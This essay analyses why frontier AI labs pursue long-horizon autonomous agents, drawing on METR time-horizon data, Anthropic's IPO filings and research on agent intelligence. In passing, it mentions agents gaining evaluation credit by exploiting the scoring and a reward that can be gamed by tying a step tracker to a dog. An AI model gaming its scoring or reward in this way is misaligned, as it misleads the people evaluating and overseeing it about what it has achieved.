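# Why frontier AI companies are building long-horizon autonomous agents

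## What long-horizon agents are, and what would explain their pursuit

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and works toward it through many steps, for hours or days, with little supervision. The frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable) are putting much of their money and research into these agents. Observers disagree about why, and the reason affects what the labs would do if circumstances changed. For example, a company that builds agents for the revenue would presumably slow down if customers lost interest, while one whose founders expect agents to transform the world might carry on at a loss for as long as someone would fund it.

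### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a person's question, then does nothing until the person types again. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy et al., 2026), a review drawing on 94 articles, describes this kind of generative AI as one-shot, meaning that it turns a prompt into an output without using tools, checking the result or breaking a large goal into steps. That description doesn't quite fit current chatbots, many of which can at least search the web. An agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps, acts through tools and responds to the results.

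Suppose an accounting program exports invoices with the day and month swapped, and its owner wants that fixed. With a chatbot, the owner pastes in the code that seems to be at fault, puts the corrected version into the program, runs it, and pastes back any error. An agent gets one instruction and access to the program's files. Ordinary software called a scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns their output to the model as new text. The model writes a command to search the files for the export code, and the scaffold returns three matches. The model opens the most likely one, writes a small test that reproduces the fault, changes the date format, and runs all the program's tests. One that used to pass now fails, because another part of the program imports the exported invoices and still reads dates in the old order. The model traces the error message to that import code, changes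 it too, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent returns the changed files with a short summary of its work.

Nobody told the agent to change the import code. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, that agents on such jobs make countless decisions "that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that handing off those decisions is the entire point of delegation.

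The invoice repair might take a programmer an hour. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. The dependence between steps matters as much as the length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Mistakes compound in this kind of work. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and could never recover from an error, it would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes therefore has to catch and correct them to finish long tasks reliably.

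Agents of this kind are already on the market. OpenAI offers Codex and Anthropic offers Claude Code, both of which began as programming tools. Google launched Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents, in November 2025, and a month later Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that made a general-purpose agent. In China, Moonshot AI advertises that its model Kimi K2.5 can direct a "swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Arbel and colleagues quote this description as a sign that swarms are becoming more common.

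### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on such work is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, a program scores them, and reviewers look for runs that gained credit by exploiting the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve relating success to task length, which one can write as

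P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, and METR takes its time horizon from that point. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10 hours.

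The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

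METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the figures on Astra to The Information. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth in a year.

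Figures like "a work week" are uncertain. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the rest relied on estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take literally METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are again partly estimates.

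The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test whether METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This problem mainly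 affects the early part of METR's chart, because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond half an hour.

A more serious doubt is that the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be marked by a program. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, because a computer can check the answer. But when METR gave models a task that needs judgement, designing new evaluations for its own researchers, the staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models' work now rates "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a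 year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Part of that gap may come from the 80% threshold, because no agent can reach it at any task length if more than a fifth of the jobs that staff hand over are impossible as stated. But the direction of the gap fits METR's experience that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

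Agents are improving very fast at software, but their progress at everything else is much less certain. This makes the labs' motives harder to infer, because customers already pay for agents to do software work, and labs also rely on that work to build their next models. A lab that cared only about revenue and a lab that cared only about automating research would both start with software.

### What "drives" can mean

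What drives the labs toward agents can be a question about what their decision-makers want. It can also be about incentives, meaning which projects attract customers, investors and staff regardless of who is in charge. Or it can be about survival, since an industry may end up full of agent-builders simply because companies that built something else went out of business.

The last two, incentives and selection, are easy to confuse. Arbel and colleagues distinguish them in a discussion of hypothetical future companies run by AIs. Incentives work through a decision-maker who sees the reward and acts accordingly. Selection works even if nobody responds to incentives, because badly organized companies run out of money and computing power, and the survivors are those that "happen to have organized themselves" well.

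All of this can be true of one company. For example, a founder might want an AI that can do biology, and think it will have to run experiments for weeks without help. Investors have little interest in biology but will pay for a programming agent, so she builds that first. Four similar start-ups stick to chatbots, and all four close within three years. The founder can truthfully say that she built agents to cure disease, her investors that the company builds them because they sell, and a historian that the company would not have lasted without them. These explanations differ only in what they imply would have happened in other circumstances. If the founder had cared nothing for biology, the investors would probably still have got their programming agent. If nobody had wanted to buy one, she might have looked for a charity to fund her, and perhaps failed.

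There are four explanations for why labs build long-horizon agents. The commercial explanation is that businesses will pay more for finished work than for answers, so labs build systems that finish work. The scientific explanation is that AI researchers set out decades ago to make a machine that pursues goals by itself, and the labs are continuing that project. A third explanation is that the labs' founders believe superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field) is coming, want to influence how it arrives, and see agents as the way to reach it. The fourth requires no particular motive, because rivals copy whatever succeeds and the training methods that work best happen to produce agents.

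The explanation based on beliefs usually involves recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their own successors, with people doing less of the work each time. RSI was once only a matter of speculation, but it now comes up in discussions of current evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from it that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, and that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away. But doubling the pace while people still direct the work is some way short of full RSI, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could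 hit a bottleneck.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Much of what outsiders know about the labs' motives comes from the labs. Blog posts and interviews are the easiest sources to find but the least useful, because they take a company little effort and nobody can check the motives professed in them. Testimony under oath is better, and so is an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, because false statements there carry legal liability. But that liability mostly affects factual claims, since a court can establish that a sales figure was false far more easily than that a chief executive never cared about curing disease.

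Private emails and plans rank higher still, because their writers were not addressing the public. But a founder trying to win over a sceptical partner will stress whatever that partner values, and when such documents come out in a lawsuit, each side's lawyers have chosen the ones that help their case.

Spending is harder to fake, and a company that commits billions of dollars to agents is serious about them. But the same computers can serve paying customers or internal research, so it is hard to infer a company's motive from how much it spends. The most informative evidence is a decision that serves one motive and visibly works against another, such as turning down a profitable contract or giving scarce computing power to research while customers wait. Even these decisions need careful interpretation, because a refusal that loses money this year may build a reputation worth more later, and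 outsiders seldom know how much the company expected to lose.

A company's own account is weak evidence of its motives. Talk of benefiting humanity helps with recruits and regulators, so an insincere founder would say much the same as a sincere one. Suppose a lab that believed in its mission would publish such a statement 95 times in 100, and a lab that wanted only money would do so 90 times in 100. Anyone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only 51% confident of sincerity after reading the statement. Commercial language is weak evidence too, because a document that invites people to buy shares has to dwell on revenue whatever the founders care about most.

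Anthropic, for example, gave METR access to unpublished material for an assessment of the company's research speed, but kept the right to redact and then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam called this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab would give that reason whether it feared a reckless race to superintelligence or wanted to protect its trade secrets.

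## The commercial explanation: agents can be sold as labour

Employers spend far more on wages than on software, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to build agents. A chatbot usually competes for a share of a company's software budget. An agent that finishes work also competes for the money the company would otherwise pay someone to do it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who put business spending on software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. Wages make up roughly half of the world's income, or tens of trillions of dollars a year.

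Anthropic made this case to investors before listing its shares in November 2026. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the company's S-1 sorted AI products into chatbots, "copilots" that sit inside one application, and "virtual collaborators" that work alone on a goal for long periods. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes the company's aim as millions of such collaborators handling assignments that take weeks. The sales figures in the S-1 are better evidence than this aim, and they suggest that some of this market already exists.

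### What a finished task is worth to a customer

The net value of handing a task to an agent is roughly

net value = pV − c − r

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, V is the value of the finished task, c is the cost of computing, and r is the cost of human review, including time spent briefing the agent. The formula assumes that a failed task has no value but does no harm.

A simple calculation illustrates why longer tasks are attractive. Suppose a programmer's time costs $100 an hour and the job is a one-hour repair, like the fix to the invoice program. The agent succeeds 90% of the time, so its work is worth $90 on average. Subtracting $5 for computing and $25 for the 15 minutes the programmer spends briefing the agent and checking the result leaves a net value of $60.

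Now suppose the job is a 40-hour project worth $4,000, and the computing costs $200. Review costs rise more slowly than the value of the work, because the programmer writes one brief and has to understand only one set of changes. If each job needs 12 minutes of attention plus three minutes for every hour of work, reviewing the project takes 2.2 hours and costs $220. At the same 90% success rate, the project's net value is $3,180, compared with $2,400 for 40 separate one-hour repairs. Review costs about a twentieth of the project's value, compared with a quarter of the value of a one-hour repair.

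The customer gains $780 from the longer job, but the lab sells $200 of computing either way. The lab benefits because the reviewer's time limits its sales less. Someone who spent all week briefing and checking agents could handle 160 one-hour repairs, which would use $800 of computing, or about 18 of the 40-hour projects, which would use about $3,600. A lab that charges for computing therefore has good reason to want its customers to delegate larger pieces of work.

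All this assumes that the agent is as reliable on the long job as on the short one, which is the hard part. An agent that can't recover from mistakes has a qⁿ chance of finishing a job, where q is its reliability per step and n is the number of steps. The 37% chance of finishing 100 steps mentioned earlier is one case of this.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
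| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, an agent has to make about a tenth as many errors per step. If the 40-hour project has 100 steps, an agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time is worth about $1,040 on it, well below the $2,400 from short repairs. At 99.9%, it is worth about $3,200. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 about triples the agent's value, even though a person watching it work for a few minutes might not notice the difference.

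Automatic tests can make up for poor reliability. Suppose the project's tests catch every failure, so the customer can rerun the agent until it passes, and a person reviews only the passing version. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, this takes 2.7 attempts on average. The extra computing costs about $350, and the net value is roughly $3,230, slightly more than the agent with a tenth of the error rate gets in a single attempt. Such tests are common in software, which gives a lab one more reason to start there. However, rerunning the agent only helps if a second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding.

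### What Anthropic and OpenAI sell

A chatbot's use of computing is limited by its user's patience. Labs usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, lists the model Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. At those prices, a question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs just under two cents. If the agent repairing the invoice program calls the model 100 times, and each time the model reads 30,000 tokens of code and test results and writes 500, the bill comes to $13. Anthropic discounts text the model has already read, which might bring the bill down to the $5 assumed above, but the repair would still cost nearly 300 times as much as the question.

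Anthropic's customers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. 华尔街见闻 reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users on Claude Enterprise spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. Comparing an average with a top 5% exaggerates the gap, and heavy users of any product spend more, but it would be hard to spend $1,500 a month just asking a chatbot questions.

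The article argues that this is why Anthropic, which is short of computing power, favours businesses over individuals. The company counts the cost of serving free users as a sales and marketing expense, and it leaves out individual subscribers when it calculates how much existing customers have increased their spending. These accounting choices are only indirect evidence of how Anthropic allocates computing power, but they suggest that management sees free users mainly as a way to reach employers.

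Claude Code is a large business. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it reported that Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion, more than double what it was at the start of the year. That was about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. Agents' true share was probably higher, because many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models and pay for the tokens separately. According to Sacra, usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but these cover simple questions sent by other companies' software as well as agents, so 79% is too high an estimate of agents' share.

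Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the spring, according to a company statement reported by Asianet Newsable. Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. The revenue Anthropic has earned is lower, because a run rate projects the latest month's revenue over a full year. The figures below come from the company's filings, as reported by Sacra and Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Those marked "about" are calculated from other figures in the same accounts.

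| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.7 billion loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

In the third quarter of 2025 revenue had been $1.4 billion. Anthropic blamed the latest loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. It presumably paid the higher prices because customers needed the computing, although its researchers may have needed it too.

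According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. A year earlier, only about 950 customers had reached $100,000. A company that cared only about revenue would build what its large customers wanted.

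OpenAI is a useful comparison because its best-known product is the world's most popular chatbot, which had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was an estimated $25 billion early in the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*, and over $40 billion by August, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May. The two companies may calculate their run rates differently, so Anthropic may not have been ahead. Even so, it caught up with OpenAI, or came close, by selling mostly to businesses.

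OpenAI has gone after the same customers as Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a command-line version of its own programming agent, Codex, in April and a cloud version in May. OpenAI has since cut its prices for developers, and Sacra says both companies now combine their programming agents with products for general office work. These launches show that OpenAI wanted the business market, but not whether it moved engineers or computers away from its consumer products. OpenAI has also tested advertisements in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Showing advertisements to a billion people is also a business, and it doesn't require agents, so the profit motive alone doesn't determine what a lab builds.

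### The computing bill and the shareholders

Labs have to reserve computers years before they know how much customers will buy. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the remainder by 2045. The payments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year, which is more than the company's run-rate revenue in October. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

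Customers have promised very little in return. Most pay for what they use and can leave, whereas Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use, as Franzen points out. According to Sacra, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recorded at the end of September. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would add about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these funds would cover the first couple of years of payments without revenue from customers, but far from all the payments up to 2030.

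A lab in this position can't easily rely on selling a better chatbot. Anthropic's run-rate revenue is already about 5% of Bajarin's $1.5 trillion figure for all business software, and it has to grow a good deal more just to pay for the computing. That money would be easier to find in what companies spend on wages. This pressure can't be the original reason for building agents, because Anthropic's agents were already selling when it signed for most of this capacity, presumably expecting them to sell more. But the commitments would make it hard for the company to stop.

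Shareholders add to the pressure. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (ABC15, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), about 19 times Sacra's estimate of its run-rate revenue. Investors who pay that much expect the company to grow. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that growth would slow and might stop. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated before the offering that the company's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes investors as increasingly nervous about the sums going into AI.

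It's unclear how much these worries affect what Anthropic builds. The founders control just over half of the ordinary votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside shareholders can't simply order a change of plan. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Management therefore has a reason to keep producing things that raise revenue soon, even if no manager personally cares about the money.

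### Whether customers are really buying labour

Big companies so far spend only a small part of their budgets on agents, which suggests that agents aren't yet replacing labour on a large scale. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year or more, but that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Even if each dollar replaced ten dollars of wages, Anthropic's products would have done work worth less than 1% of what these companies spend. Bajarin takes the low figure as a sign that "we are so early", but it's equally consistent with agents being useful to programmers and not to many other people.

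Modest time savings would also be enough to justify the spending per person. If an office worker's time costs $100 an hour, an employer paying $75 a month in AI fees breaks even when the worker saves 45 minutes a month. Even the heavy Claude Code user at $1,500 a month needs to save only 15 hours, less than a tenth of a full-time job. These are break-even figures, and customers often save much more than they pay. But Anthropic's revenue doesn't show that agents have taken over whole jobs, because a large number of employers paying for modest savings would produce the same revenue.

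Some evidence points to bigger gains. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing business customers spend roughly nine times what they did a year earlier. They wouldn't do that if they had found agents useless, though some may be spending heavily on experiments they will later drop. Sacra notes that the accounting firm PwC reportedly cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. Most of the 10 weeks may have been waiting, so the saving in labour could be much smaller. Anthropic also told investors that customers took up Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If that lasts, it will be harder to argue that agents are useful only to programmers.

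Some of the revenue does not come from selling labour. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, so revenue could fall quickly if a few of them switched supplier.

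Customers worried about cost are trying to lower it, which worries the labs. Many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the quarterly increase would have been about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

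Anthropic answers the complaint about cost by saying that agents are getting cheaper. It told investors that Opus 5.5 had reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If Anthropic's own revenue per task fell by as much, it would have to sell two-thirds more tasks to earn the same total. In the illustrative one-hour repair, the customer pays $5 for work worth $100, and a rival with an equally good model could offer to do it for $4. Competition like this could leave the labs collecting only a little more than the cost of electricity and chips, even if agents did a great deal of the world's work. The commercial explanation still holds if the labs fail to capture wages, as long as they believe they can or fear what will happen if a rival does.

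Many customers also hesitate for reasons other than price. Anthropic itself lists confident wrong answers, changing usage limits, and the retirement of older models that a customer's processes depend on. The last two make it harder to think of agents as labour. An employer would be less willing to build a department around an experienced accountant if her employment agency could replace her at a few months' notice.

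A lab can also lose sales by moving into its customers' businesses. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that the contract-review software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that sells finished work will eventually compete with companies that buy its models to sell finished work themselves. Anthropic accepted that risk, which suggests that it expects finished work to be worth more than the sales it loses.

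### How much autonomy profit can explain

Profit explains fairly well why labs would want agents to take on longer jobs. Whether it explains full autonomy, with no person checking the result, depends on how much damage the agent's failures do. The formula so far leaves out that damage. Suppose a failure on the 40-hour project costs the customer D dollars if nobody catches it, and a reviewer catches four failures out of five. If the agent fails 10% of the time, dropping the review saves $220 but adds an average loss of 8% of D, so it pays only if D is below $2,750. A faulty internal report might cost less than that, but a mistake in a company's payment system would almost certainly cost more.

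If the agent failed only 1% of the time, dropping the review would save money for any D up to $27,500. So a customer who cares only about money will want to supervise an unreliable agent closely and a reliable one much less, but will probably always want to check the most important work. As agents improve, customers will have a financial reason to give them autonomy over one kind of task after another.

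Labs have a stronger incentive than their customers to remove human review. A reviewer who can check 18 projects a week limits how much computing the customer can use, and the lab earns nothing from the reviewer's salary. If the customer stops checking, the lab can sell more computing, while the customer bears most of the damage from mistakes as long as contracts can assign it to them. But Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear whether contractual limits on its liability will hold up, or when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. The company also warned that human reviewers may not keep pace with autonomous systems, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. A lab that expected to pay for its agents' mistakes would have much more reason to keep people involved.

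Customers also don't need an agent that chooses its own goals. A law firm will pay for an agent that checks ten thousand contracts overnight without asking a question, but it has no obvious use for one that decides the firm should change its line of business. The commercial case is also weaker for work the labs don't sell. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that builds its own successors, which customers can't order. Anthropic can still justify this work commercially, since better models attract customers, but the returns are distant and uncertain, and sales figures can't show whether money is the reason for it.

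## The scientific explanation: building an agent is what the field set out to do

One long tradition of AI research defines intelligence as the ability to act well, so researchers in it see a system that only answers questions as unfinished. They would want to build agents even if nobody bought them. Haque and colleagues call the ambition to make machines that learn, reason and act autonomously the core driving force of AI research. They were reviewing the literature on agents, which gives them some reason to see the field's history that way, but the tradition certainly exists. One of its members expressed its definition of intelligence as an equation three years before he co-founded DeepMind. Other researchers care less about intelligence itself than about what it could help them discover, and they want to use agents as scientific instruments.

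### Intelligence as success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. After surveying about 70 existing definitions, they settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, a rule that produces an observation and a reward after every action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines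 what earns it, so nobody has to explain the goal to the agent. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, that guess would be right only 18% of the time and "two heads" would be right 81%, so an intelligent agent would notice the bias and switch.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations, in keeping with Occam's razor. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

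Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of one and two bits and so weights of 1/2 and 1/4. A specialist that scores 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other gets 0.5 overall. A generalist that scores 0.8 in both gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, a higher total even though the specialist does better in the environment with more weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score for the same reason. It played chess brilliantly, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

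Planning far ahead matters too. Researchers often discount later rewards, for instance by counting each step's reward 5% less than the previous one's, which gives an agent little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected any such limit because "for every horizon there is a task that needs a larger horizon". In their example of a playground slide, an agent earns a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to climb, even though sliding down on the next turn earns at least five times as much as two turns of rest.

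Under this definition, a chatbot is an agent that does only very short tasks, and an agent that also succeeded at longer ones would be more intelligent. Someone who accepts the definition and wants to build intelligent machines needs no other reason to work on long-horizon agents. One such person was Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

The labs are not trying to raise Υ, however. Nobody can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The weights don't match the labs' priorities either. A program that described a company's payment system would be very long, so success at debugging that system would add almost nothing to Υ.

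The field also had other ideas of what intelligence is. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one of several competing definitions. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever bet on language models at OpenAI because he believed compression is intelligence, while DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning. Compressing text well requires predicting it well, but not acting on anything. The agent tradition explains what people like Legg wanted, but the idea that led to ChatGPT came from outside it.

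### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a more recent argument for agents, based on the limits of human data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that language models learn mostly by imitating people, and that the labs have used up or will soon use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. More human data of the same kind wouldn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet.

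Asking people to rate a model's answers doesn't remove the limit. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the model can't learn a strategy that is better than the expert realizes. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of a model's actions. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and predict that it will work, but baking the cake and asking someone how it tastes is more informative.

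Their third step is that the data has to improve as the system does, which happens if the system learns from the results of its own actions. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trying steps in a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI that learned only from the human thought of its time. It might have explained physics by spirits 5,000 years ago, and would have used Newton's laws 300 years ago. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

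Finally, Silver and Sutton argue that agents should operate in long "streams" of experience instead of short conversations. Discovering a material or teaching someone a language takes months, and many of the necessary steps bring no immediate benefit.

The argument for this last step, which leads to long-horizon agents, is weaker than the rest. AlphaProof learned from a huge number of quick attempts that a computer could check. An agent whose attempts each took a month would see only 12 outcomes a year, so it would learn very slowly unless many copies shared what they found. Silver and Sutton acknowledge a similar problem, that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays might naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Labs have good scientific reasons to let systems learn by acting, but it doesn't follow that the systems should work for months without supervision.

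Silver and Sutton propose that users state a goal, such as "improve my fitness", which a neural network would turn into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback would correct the reward if it went wrong. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with the general direction but objects that an agent can adapt without learning what people intended. If the reward depended on a step count, for example, the user could increase it by tying the tracker to her dog. Silver and Sutton accept that their method doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

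Both men have since acted on the argument. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. These moves are better evidence of what they believe than the paper is, although Silver may not have given up much by leaving, since his company reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

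### Agents as instruments of discovery

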